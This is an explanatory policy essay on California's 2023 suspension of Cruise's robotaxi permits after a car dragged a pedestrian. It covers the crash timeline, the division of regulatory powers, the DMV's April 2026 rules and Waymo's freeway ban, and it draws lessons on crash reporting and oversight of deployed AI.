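# Lessons of California's Cruise suspension for regulating deployed AI

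## What happened to Cruise in California in October 2023?

Cruise, a San Francisco subsidiary of General Motors (GM), built autonomous vehicles (AVs), which can drive without a person controlling or watching them, and ran them as taxis. On October 24, 2023, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's permits to operate without drivers. The DMV judged the cars unsafe and found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, which can mean omitting a material fact or stating a false one. Cruise never got those permits back, and within fourteen months GM stopped funding the taxi business.

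Lawmakers now face a similar problem with AI more broadly. They must work out how to stop a system that is already in public use when the company running it holds most of the evidence about what it did.

### The regulators and the permits

The DMV issues permits to test and operate AVs on California's public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) separately licenses passenger service in AVs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal agency for vehicle safety, defects and recalls.

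The DMV issues three kinds of permit. The most basic allows testing on any public road in the state with a safety driver, a person in the car who can take over (California DMV, 2025). A driverless testing permit removes the need for a safety driver but limits the cars to approved places, hours, speeds and weather. According to San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, the operator identifies these conditions, which engineers call the car's operational design domain. A deployment permit lets a company offer its cars to the public as a business, outside any testing program.

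Cruise obtained all three. The California DMV (2021) allowed it to test with a safety driver in 2015, to test without one in October 2020, and to deploy in September 2021. At first, the deployment permit covered only parts of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph, and in no worse than light rain or fog. Applicants had to show $5 million in insurance or a bond, and to certify that they had tested their vehicles and considered them safe for public roads. The permit therefore relied heavily on the company's own assurances from the start. The CPUC then authorized Cruise to collect fares, and paid driverless rides began in June 2022.

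By the summer of 2023 Cruise was expanding fast, and city officials were complaining that its stalled cars blocked streets and emergency crews. In August a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the company then halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

### The crash

Most of the public record of the crash comes from investigators whom Cruise hired. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's data, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with officials. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the CPUC, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Philip Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible. If they do, their findings against the company deserve extra weight.

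At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, an empty Cruise car heading south was stopped at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street, which becomes Fifth Street across Market Street. A Nissan with a human driver waited in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated toward the far crosswalk, where a woman started to cross against the pedestrian signal. The times below are measured from when the Cruise car hit her.

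| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk, in the Cruise car's lane. The car is moving at about 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 | She leaves that lane. The Cruise car has sped up to about 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in front of the Nissan. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. |
| −0.78 | Thrown off the Nissan, she enters the Cruise car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
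| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering, at 19.1 mph. |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel runs over her a quarter of a second later. |
| 1.78 | The Cruise car stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath, and reaches 7.7 mph. |
| 5.8 | The software registers a mismatch between the wheels and begins a final stop. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on. |

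The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries, and Cruise settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million, as Mathews reported in *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (2024).

The car dragged the woman for seven seconds because its software had misclassified the collision. When a Cruise car detected a collision, its software estimated which side of the car had been hit and chose a response. It made an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but after a side collision it pulled over to the outermost lane, out of traffic. The software located the impact from the positions of objects it had been tracking just beforehand. Just before this collision, the car's own body hid most of the woman from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. Only her raised leg was in view, bent out toward the next lane. The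 software therefore placed her at the side of the car, recorded a side collision and started to pull over.

The car might still have stayed where it was by luck, because it had already stopped in the outermost lane, which should have counted as an acceptable place to stop. But its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the location and moved the car on.

A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person. Her body resisted the car's motion until the wheels turned at different speeds. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car. Koopman notes that the pullover might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

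Apart from the map, Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car misjudged where the woman was and, based on that error, carried out a maneuver that Cruise had designed for safety. A regulator inspecting the car for defective parts would have found none.

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car may have been unable to avoid hitting the pedestrian, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman disagrees, partly because, by Exponent's own calculations, braking the instant she entered the lane would have stopped the car short of her. Instead, about half a second passed before the software commanded hard braking, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph at impact. Koopman also objects that the car had earlier more than doubled its speed while she was walking across its lane. The software predicted that she would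 be gone by the time the car arrived, but California's traffic law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. In a shorter article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) concedes that readers may think some reaction delay is inevitable in a real system. The objection about speed is more persuasive because it does not depend on a perfect reaction in the last second.

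Cruise's own consultants and its critic do agree about the dragging. Exponent wrote that an alert driver who had just felt such an impact "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation." The car could also have asked for guidance from Cruise's remote staff in Arizona, who were connected to it within five seconds of the impact. But it had started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and was already pulling over when they connected. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed such quick pullovers in response to public anger about stalled robotaxis. The published parts of Exponent's report do not confirm this, but if it is true, public pressure over stalled cars helped create the hazard.

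Although Cruise could hardly have foreseen exactly how the woman would end up in its car's lane, it could have foreseen that one of its cars would someday hit a person, and that the car should then stay where it was until someone had checked the scene.

### The suspension

Cruise kept its fleet on the road after the crash. Its staff met DMV officials on October 3, but the officials left the meeting unaware of the dragging. The DMV received the complete video ten days later. On October 24 it issued two orders, one for each of Cruise's driverless permits.

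The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) for Cruise's deployment permit cites two grounds from the state's AV regulations: the cars were not safe for the public's operation, and Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology. In the order on the driverless testing permit, the California DMV (2023) found that an act or omission by Cruise had made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public, and that the danger was serious enough to require immediate suspension.

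These four grounds rest on only two facts. The car's pullover with the woman underneath supports the findings that the cars were unsafe and that the DMV had to act immediately. Cruise's failure to mention the pullover on October 3 supports the findings of misrepresentation and unreasonable risk. The DMV did not hold the initial impact against Cruise, so the orders would have stood even if Exponent were entirely right in its disagreement with Koopman.

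The DMV wrote that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to react safely when a pedestrian is involved in an incident, but it did not claim to have proved a defect. It applied the same concern to the test fleet, although the car in the crash had been running under the deployment permit. Cruise then had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies. It could request a hearing, but doing so would not pause the suspension.

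The California DMV set no end date for either order and said in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that it would not reinstate the permits until Cruise had met its requirements. These included an analysis of the crash's root cause, evidence that Cruise had tested its fixes, and a detailed explanation of why it had not shared the complete footage at first. Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver on board.

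The DMV told Cruise that its permits were "suspended" and enclosed a form for requesting reinstatement, so Cruise had a legal way to get them back. Some later accounts use the word "revoked" instead, including the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing.

### The end of the company

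The order applied only in California, but within days Cruise had stopped driverless operations everywhere. Fortune (2023) reported that the company called this a step "to rebuild public trust." Cruise soon withdrew its cars with human drivers too. On November 2 it filed a recall of 950 vehicles with NHTSA to update their software. The update would have kept the car stationary on October 2.

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive and co-founder, resigned, and his co-founder Dan Kan left a day later. By January 2024, eleven employees who had some part in briefing regulators had left, according to the Quinn Emanuel report in Cruise's filing. In December 2023, Cruise laid off 24 percent of its almost 4,000 employees. GM had until then let Cruise run largely on its own, but it now replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and, as Mathews describes, became directly involved in daily operations.

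GM announced on December 10, 2024, that it would stop funding the robotaxi work (GM, 2024), though the Assembly's background paper dates this to October 2024. The company cited the considerable time and resources needed to scale the business, an increasingly competitive robotaxi market, and its own priorities for capital. It expected the restructuring to save more than $1 billion a year. On a call with investors that day, the chief financial officer, Paul Jacobson, said GM had talked to potential outside investors and found no option that served its shareholders. Cruise was costing about $2 billion a year, on top of the $10 billion GM had already put in, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*.

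The DMV's suspension probably brought forward GM's decision to end Cruise's robotaxi business, though the company's losses had already made that decision likely. Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million, as Michigan Public (2024) reported from GM's filings, so it was at risk whatever its regulators did. GM did not mention the suspension among its reasons, but a parent company has little cause to bring it up while explaining a strategy to investors. Reuters' *GM takes full control of Cruise in autonomous personal vehicle shift* (2025) places the decision after a year of trying to overcome the problems that began with the crash. Cruise spent that year without driverless service in its home market while its rival Waymo kept driving, which must have made catching up slower and more expensive.

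In February 2025, GM completed its takeover of Cruise and moved the remaining engineers to work on driver assistance for privately owned cars. Cruise cut about half of its remaining staff at the same time, as Hope reported in *Cruise Jobs Lost as General Motors Takes Complete Control* (2025). When the California DMV updated its permit lists that March, Cruise was on none of them, including the list for testing with a safety driver.

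## Who could take Cruise's cars off the road, and how well did those powers work?

### How a permit suspension works

The California DMV could stop Cruise in a day because driverless cars need the agency's permission to use the state's public roads. Once it suspended the permits, any driverless trip would have been unlawful and the police could have impounded the car, as the DMV warned in its order. The agency did not need a court's approval or a prior hearing.

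Cruise could challenge the decision only afterwards. It had five days to request a hearing on its deployment permit, and the DMV then had to hold one within 21 days. For the driverless testing permit, Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing before the DMV's own director or a representative, according to the DMV's second order. Neither request would have paused the suspension, so even a successful challenge could have left the fleet idle for weeks.

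Cruise disputed the DMV's account in public but appears not to have requested either hearing, so the dispute apparently never came before a hearing officer. Its spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the company had shown officials the complete video several times on October 3. The DMV stood by its order, and the California Highway Patrol, whose officers had attended the same meeting, backed the DMV.

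A suspension also shifts the burden of uncertainty from the public to the company. On October 24 the DMV did not know whether the dragging was a freak event or a sign of a wider fault. If the DMV had needed to prove a fault before acting, the public would have carried the risk during the investigation. Instead, Cruise bore the cost of the suspension until it could show that it had corrected the problem. That gave the company a strong reason to produce evidence quickly, but it also made a mistaken suspension expensive.

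### An all-or-nothing power

The same power was too blunt for smaller problems. Under the rules that took effect in 2018, the DMV could act against a company only by suspending or revoking a permit, according to the California State Assembly's background paper. It could choose which permit to suspend, and in October 2023 it left in place Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver. But it could not order a company to run fewer cars or to stay out of one neighborhood.

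The gap mattered in August 2023, when Cruise's cars froze at intersections and blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire truck. The DMV considered these incidents serious but did not want to shut the service down, so it negotiated, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet of about 300 cars. CalMatters wrote that the DMV "ordered" the cut, while the Assembly's paper calls it voluntary. "Voluntary" fits the law better, although Cruise was bargaining with an agency that could have suspended its permits.

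The deal reduced the number of cars that could get in the way but did not change how each car would behave after hitting a pedestrian. About six weeks later, one of the remaining cars dragged the woman along Fifth Street.

Before Cruise, the DMV had taken action against only one AV company, Pony.ai. In October 2021 the software in one of its test cars shut down, and the car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds. A diagnostic check had mistaken a tiny rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location. The DMV quickly withdrew the company's permit. NHTSA accepted Pony.ai's correction to the code as sufficient for the three affected cars, but the DMV did not let the company back on the road until late 2022, and then only with a safety driver. NHTSA had to decide whether the company had fixed a known defect, while the DMV had to decide whether it trusted the company to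 drive without anyone in the car.

### Divided authority

Four authorities had some say over Cruise's cars, and only the DMV could remove them from California's roads at once.

| Authority | What it oversees | What it did about Cruise in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Whether AVs may drive on the state's public roads, and under what conditions | Negotiated the fleet cut in August and suspended both driverless permits on October 24 |
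| CPUC | Whether a company may carry passengers in AVs | Approved paid service at all hours in early August and suspended passenger service on October 24 |
| NHTSA | Vehicle safety, defects and recalls across the country | Opened an investigation on October 16 and received Cruise's recall report on November 2 |
| San Francisco | Local streets and emergency services, with no veto over AVs | Asked the CPUC to stay and reconsider its August approval |

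In August the CPUC voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, but about a week later the DMV asked Cruise to take half its cars off the street. According to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city had wanted the CPUC to set safety requirements before allowing the expansion. After the vote, City Attorney David Chiu filed motions to stay the decision, citing interference with first responders, public transit and construction workers. His application for a rehearing was still pending in late October, when the DMV suspended Cruise's permits.

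Part of the explanation may be that the CPUC looks mainly at passengers, and an empty car that blocks a fire engine puts no passengers at risk. The same focus seems to have shaped the CPUC's first response to the October crash, even though the injured woman had been underneath the car. According to the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise filed, the employee who phoned the CPUC on October 3 recalled that its analyst asked mainly about passenger safety, and specifically whether anyone had been riding in the car.

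Overlap also has advantages. In the Cruise case, a second regulator helped the DMV discover the dragging, which it had missed in its own briefing. The DMV wrote in both suspension orders that it had learned of the dragging only through "discussion with another government agency." A DMV spokesperson, Anita Gore, told CalMatters that this agency was NHTSA.

The information moved slowly, however. NHTSA received the full video within hours of its meeting with Cruise on October 3. At 3:30 that afternoon, officials from San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department watched it as many as half a dozen times and asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath. The DMV, which had met Cruise that morning, received the footage on October 13. For up to ten days, city officials who had no power to stop the cars knew more about the crash than the DMV, which did. Requiring agencies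 to share crash evidence routinely would have kept the benefit of having a second agency review it, without relying on a chance conversation.

Separate powers also let one agency close a gap left by another. The CPUC separately suspended Cruise on October 24 and, unlike the DMV, barred it from carrying passengers even with a safety driver on board.

### The rules of April 2026

The DMV issued draft rules in August 2024 and adopted new regulations on April 28, 2026. The regulations let it impose operational restrictions, which limit a permit without suspending it (California DMV, 2026, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). The DMV can now order a company to run fewer cars, as it had to negotiate with Cruise to do. It can also limit the area, types of road, speed, hours or weather in which the cars operate, or require a test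 driver or support worker in the car. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data on how it has dealt with the problem.

Companies also face more scrutiny before they start. The old rules did not require them to progress from one permit to the next. They must now test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply for deployment. Ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage, and vehicles over 10,000 pounds must complete 500,000.

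They must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The law firm Covington counts at least 14 areas it must cover, and notes that the DMV will assess the substance and may bring in outside technical experts. Cruise's 2021 permit relied on the company's own assurance, whereas a safety case gives officials reasoning they can check. Officials reviewing one for Cruise's cars might have asked, for example, how the software would distinguish a frontal collision from a side collision if it stopped detecting the person. But the company still writes the document, and reviewers could easily miss a hazard that its engineers had not thought of.

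The rules give local officials their first direct control over where AVs go in an emergency. Police or fire officials can send a company an electronic geofencing message that marks out an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. A blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, showed why this might be needed. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to the Assembly's paper, and Mayor Lurie finally contacted Waymo's chief executive himself. Companies must now answer such calls within 30 seconds.

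Police can also issue a "notice of noncompliance" when an AV breaks a traffic law. Previously, they could not easily cite an AV because there was no driver to ticket. The notice is probably the weakest of the new tools. It carries no set penalty, and according to the Assembly's paper, it is unclear what the DMV may do with one. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the agency relies on the company that received the notice to forward it.

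Authority is still divided between the DMV and the CPUC after the changes, and the CPUC's separate requirements still apply. In August 2026, the CPUC approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new Waymo vehicle that the DMV had already approved, according to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

### The freeway ban on Waymo

Waymo gave the DMV its first prominent chance to use the new restrictions. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On May 18, seven more cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

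NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, describes the company's response. An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area incidents, and in June the company decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It updated the vehicles' software to better recognize construction zones and slow down near them. Waymo began to resume freeway operations on June 25, and public rides began returning on July 29, first in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

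The update did not solve the problem. Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, according to recall documents summarized in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In early November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Around the same time, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

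On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in California. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that these operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety" and that the incidents had continued despite "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after May 18 (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). It is unclear whether the DMV had imposed any of those restrictions or was referring to Waymo's own.

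The ban has no end date. To have it lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are supposed to handle (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Meanwhile, it can carry passengers on ordinary streets, and it plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

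Although the order applied only in California, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On November 19 it filed two recalls with NHTSA, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It had finished the update for hand signals but was still developing the freeway fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers reported that by November 30 Waymo still had no permanent fix and was keeping its cars off freeways.

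This is a better result than the DMV could have expected under the old rules. By September 2025, Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California. Nobody had been hurt in the closed-lane incidents, so a full suspension would have been hard to justify, and the DMV would probably have had to bargain as it did with Cruise. Instead, it stopped the one activity that worried it and let the rest of the service continue.

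Because Waymo needs a permit, the ban also lets the DMV decide when the company's cars are ready to return to the freeway. In the June recall, Waymo made that decision itself, as well as designing and installing the remedy. The DMV's caution seems reasonable, because a software update is hard for outsiders to evaluate, even though it is easy to install. NHTSA is now investigating a similar case, in which Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. Most of those violations happened after the company said it had deployed a fix.

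### The case against state permits

Critics can object that such powers keep a useful technology off the road. Potter notes Waymo's claim that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95 percent fewer serious ones. If those figures are right, passengers who switch from a Waymo to a human driver face more danger. Regulators may also be too cautious by habit, because the public can see the crashes that AVs cause but not the ones they prevent.

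This is a strong argument against suspending Waymo altogether, but a much weaker one against the freeway ban. An average over all of Waymo's driving is poor evidence of how its cars behave in a freeway construction zone, where the people most at risk are workers standing in the road. A narrow restriction also preserves most of the benefit shown in the figures.

A second objection is that the DMV has too much discretion. It can refuse or revoke a permit over an "unreasonable risk," which the regulations do not define, and it decides whether an application is sufficient. Covington adds that seven kinds of change to an AV service, including a change in its days of operation, require a permit modification, which means more mileage and paperwork. A company could spend heavily on a service without knowing what will satisfy the agency. But the broad wording also allowed the DMV to act against Cruise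 over a hazard that no specific rule covered. Quick review by someone outside the DMV would address much of the objection while still letting the agency act first.

Finally, there is a case for replacing state permits with one federal framework. The same software drives Waymo's cars in every state, so separate state reviews would duplicate work and might impose conflicting demands. California's reporting duties already overlap with NHTSA's. Some of California's design requirements, such as a visible sign that the car is driving itself, may intrude on matters that federal law reserves for NHTSA. Courts could then strike them down under preemption, which lets federal law override state law. Covington reports that leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn or negate the new rules. Waymo's nationwide pause can also support their side, since a decision by one state's officials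 ended freeway rides for people in Arizona, Florida and Texas.

But NHTSA, unlike the DMV, does not currently issue a general operating permit that it could suspend. It has encouraged AV companies to publish safety assessments for nearly a decade, but these are voluntary, and it neither approves them nor comments on them. In 2023, it already had the full video of the Cruise crash when it opened an investigation, and the cars kept driving. If Congress removed the state permits without giving NHTSA a similar power, companies would have fewer rules to follow, but no agency could suspend a company's permits as the DMV suspended Cruise's on October 24.

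## What can a regulator do when it depends on the company's own account?

When Cruise briefed the DMV at 11:30 a.m. on October 3, more than a hundred of its employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, but the DMV's officials left the meeting without knowing it. Most of the evidence about how that happened comes from the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise filed with the CPUC.

### What Cruise knew

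Cruise's contractors reached the scene within about 15 minutes. One saw blood and skin on the road, two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. His photographs were in the company's incident database by 2:23 a.m.

Cruise's managers were mostly following the news coverage. Early stories and a fire department statement blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. One vice president wrote that the company was "under siege." Cruise played reporters a slowed-down version of a 14-second clip that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the Cruise car dragged her.

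At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, told colleagues in a company chat channel that the car had moved after the impact, probably with the woman underneath. The crisis team discussed this at 6:00. The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, reached staff at 6:28, and senior leaders discussed the car's movement at 6:45. The leaders chose not to correct their public statement. Well into the afternoon, the press team was still telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian."

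Around 12:40 p.m. the engineering and safety teams asked senior leaders whether to ground the fleet until there was a fix. Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify it. The DMV had the power to overrule them but did not know that grounding the fleet was in question.

### What Cruise told each agency

Cruise's staff planned to play the full video at each briefing and answer any questions, but not to raise the dragging themselves.

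| Who | Briefing on October 3 | When they got the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Cruise played the video twice over a poor connection. Nobody discussed the dragging. | Did not ask for more information |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | The video kept cutting out. Cruise's spoken summary left out the dragging. | October 3, 1:40 p.m. |
| DMV, 11:30 a.m. | Cruise's spoken summary left out the dragging. The two sides disagree about the video. | October 13 |
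| CPUC, about 12:30 p.m. | Cruise gave a summary by phone, without the dragging. | October 19 |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | The video played properly. Officials asked about the movement and Cruise confirmed it. | Watched it in the meeting |

The NHTSA briefing is the hardest to excuse. On the morning of the meeting, NHTSA emailed Cruise to ask how the car moved "following impact" and whether Cruise could tell that someone was trapped underneath. While preparing, Cruise's deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly," and the team drafted an answer in case it came up. The video failed during the meeting, and at least two people present said that Wood at one point paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody gave the prepared answer. Cruise's defense was that it expected regulators to ask,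 but NHTSA had already asked in writing.

The DMV maintains that the footage it saw on October 3 ended when the car first stopped. Nearly all the Cruise employees at the meeting recalled Wood playing the full video, though one agreed with the DMV. A forensic search of Wood's computer was inconclusive. In Cruise's favor, its staff remember that when it showed the DMV a longer recording from six cameras on October 13, an official objected that this was not the video the DMV had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. The DMV had therefore probably seen some nine-camera footage on October 3, but it may not have seen the end.

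Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise probably played or tried to play the full video, and that a bad connection probably hid the dragging. It also called the dispute over which video Wood played "beside the point," because Cruise never told the DMV what had happened. That seems right. The answer matters for judging Cruise's motives, but the DMV needed the information either way.

The CPUC had a similar dispute with Cruise. A Cruise employee recalled offering to show the CPUC's analyst the video, but the analyst denied this in a sworn declaration. When Cruise answered the CPUC's written questions on October 19, it described the pullover but still left out the woman under the car, although the attached video showed her.

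The agencies could have protected themselves better by demanding the recording immediately. NHTSA asked for it before its briefing and had it that afternoon. The CPUC asked on October 5 but gave Cruise two weeks to respond. The DMV did not request it in writing until October 10, four days after Forbes published a local politician's claim that the car had dragged the woman. Under the April 2026 rules, the DMV can act against a company that fails to respond to a preliminary request for information, according to the California State Assembly's background paper.

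### The written reports

Cruise also had to report the crash in writing under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required companies since 2021 to report crashes involving automated driving. In 2023 a company had to report a crash like this one within a day and update the report after 10 and 30 days. The report was to include "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details."

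Cruise assigned the report to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging. He sent his draft to three colleagues senior to him, including Fenrick. In the final version, "launching" the pedestrian was changed to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m. on October 3, almost an hour after sending NHTSA the full video.

Before filing the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for updates on the incident, particularly on the pedestrian. One replied that there were none, meaning that he had no news of her medical condition. The paralegal took this to cover the whole incident and, without a lawyer's review, filed a report stating that nothing had changed.

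Of the three reports, only the 30-day one described the dragging. Cruise filed it on November 3, after GM had pressed the company to include the dragging and ten days after the DMV suspended Cruise's permits.

### Poor judgment or deceit?

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find evidence establishing that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead them. Its best argument is that Cruise gave the full video to NHTSA and showed it to city officials on the same day, which would have been odd if Cruise had been trying to hide the dragging from the DMV.

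There are reasons to be cautious about the firm's findings. Cruise and GM were its clients, it interviewed none of the regulators, and it was still reviewing documents when it published. Several contractors and remote operators who might have known about the dragging early declined to talk or did not reply. The firm also heard secondhand that an employee had said "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV meeting. It reasoned that relief after the meeting does not prove there had been a plan. That is fair, but people who believed that the DMV had missed the dragging had a duty to call the agency back, and nobody did.

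Cruise publicly accepted the findings and said it would follow all of the firm's recommendations. Ten months later, it accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the agency's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. That admission sounds worse than the firm's findings. Cruise made it in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it if the company meets set conditions.

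The two accounts overlap less than they seem to. The criminal charge concerns the written report, while Quinn Emanuel's defense of Cruise rests mainly on Cruise's attempts to play the video at the briefings. An intent to "influence" an investigation is also broader than a plan to conceal, since it could include steering investigators toward the Nissan. And a company may admit to a charge because a trial would be worse for it. Still, Cruise formally accepted criminal responsibility, and that admission should carry more weight than a finding by a law firm that Cruise and GM had hired.

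A regulator cannot wait to find out whether a company left something out of its account deliberately or by mistake. In Cruise's case, resolving that question took over a year, and the cars would have been equally dangerous either way. The duty to report should therefore apply regardless of motive, and intent should affect only the punishment.

### What a reporting rule should require

Because the order required "post-crash details" as well as an account of what happened before and during the crash, prosecutors could show that Cruise's report, which left out the dragging, was incomplete. Some Cruise employees thought the order only required them to notify NHTSA that a crash had happened. If it had asked for just the date, place, vehicles and injuries, Cruise could have filled in every box truthfully without mentioning the dragging.

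Regulators should also require companies to correct their earlier statements promptly when they learn more. First reports often contain mistakes, and companies would report later if a regulator punished every one. Cruise's reporting problem went beyond a single crash. Under its consent order with NHTSA, the company reviewed its earlier reports and amended four that lacked necessary details about how its automated driving system had behaved.

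A larger gap in California's rules was that the 2018 regulations required companies to send the DMV crash reports only for cars running under a testing permit. The car that dragged the woman was running under a deployment permit, so Cruise concluded that it did not have to file the DMV's AV collision form, which includes a narrative. It sent the DMV only a standard accident form with insurance information. Companies therefore had to report less about cars carrying the public than about cars still in testing. The rules also left the DMV, the only agency that could stop Cruise immediately, relying on a meeting and a video call.

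The April 2026 rules closed this gap. Companies must now send the DMV crash reports whatever permit they hold, in the federal format, and must continue even if NHTSA drops its own requirement. According to the Assembly's paper, they must also report:

- immobilizations, in which a car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, including whether it blocked an emergency vehicle
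- system failures that prevent the car from driving itself reliably
- total miles driven
- sudden hard braking, for test vehicles only

The DMV had previously learned about stalled cars from social media and the news. An incident count means little without mileage figures, because a company with twice as many crashes as its rival may have driven ten times as far.

Meanwhile, NHTSA has loosened the federal order. Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report a serious crash, including any that kills someone, sends someone to a hospital or involves a pedestrian. They report less serious crashes monthly, and only those that meet certain criteria, such as expected damage of more than $1,000. They no longer file updates at fixed intervals but must report materially new information by the 15th of the following month. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026),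 NHTSA decided to keep these terms and said it was planning to make the order a permanent regulation.

Dropping the fixed updates is defensible, since Cruise's ten-day report shows how easily they become a formality. But the new deadline for corrections is too long. If Cruise had filed the same incomplete report under today's order, it would have had until November 15 to correct it, three weeks after the DMV suspended its permits. A deadline of a few days would be more sensible for a serious crash.

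NHTSA declined to require independent verification of companies' crash reports. It argued that this would delay the reports and add to the burden on companies, and that it already checks police reports, news stories and complaints. Consumer Reports objects in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that companies can claim confidentiality for the narrative. Outsiders will find it harder to spot omissions if they cannot read what a company wrote. NHTSA says it cannot pass confidential business information to third parties, including state governments. A state without its own reporting rule could therefore have no right to read the most useful part of a crash report, even if it has the power to stop the fleet.

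### What the omission cost

Cruise paid three penalties for what it failed to tell regulators.

The CPUC opened its case in December 2023. Its *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered $75,000. A CPUC judge asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full details. Cruise raised its offer to that amount, and Claims Journal (2024) reported in June that the CPUC had accepted it. The agency rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist (2024).

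NHTSA penalized Cruise in September 2024 (Chapman, *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*, 2024), and the criminal fine followed in November.

| Authority | Reason | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC | Withholding the full details for 15 days | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Incomplete crash reports | $1,500,000 |
| Federal prosecutors | A false record in a federal investigation | $500,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2,112,500** |

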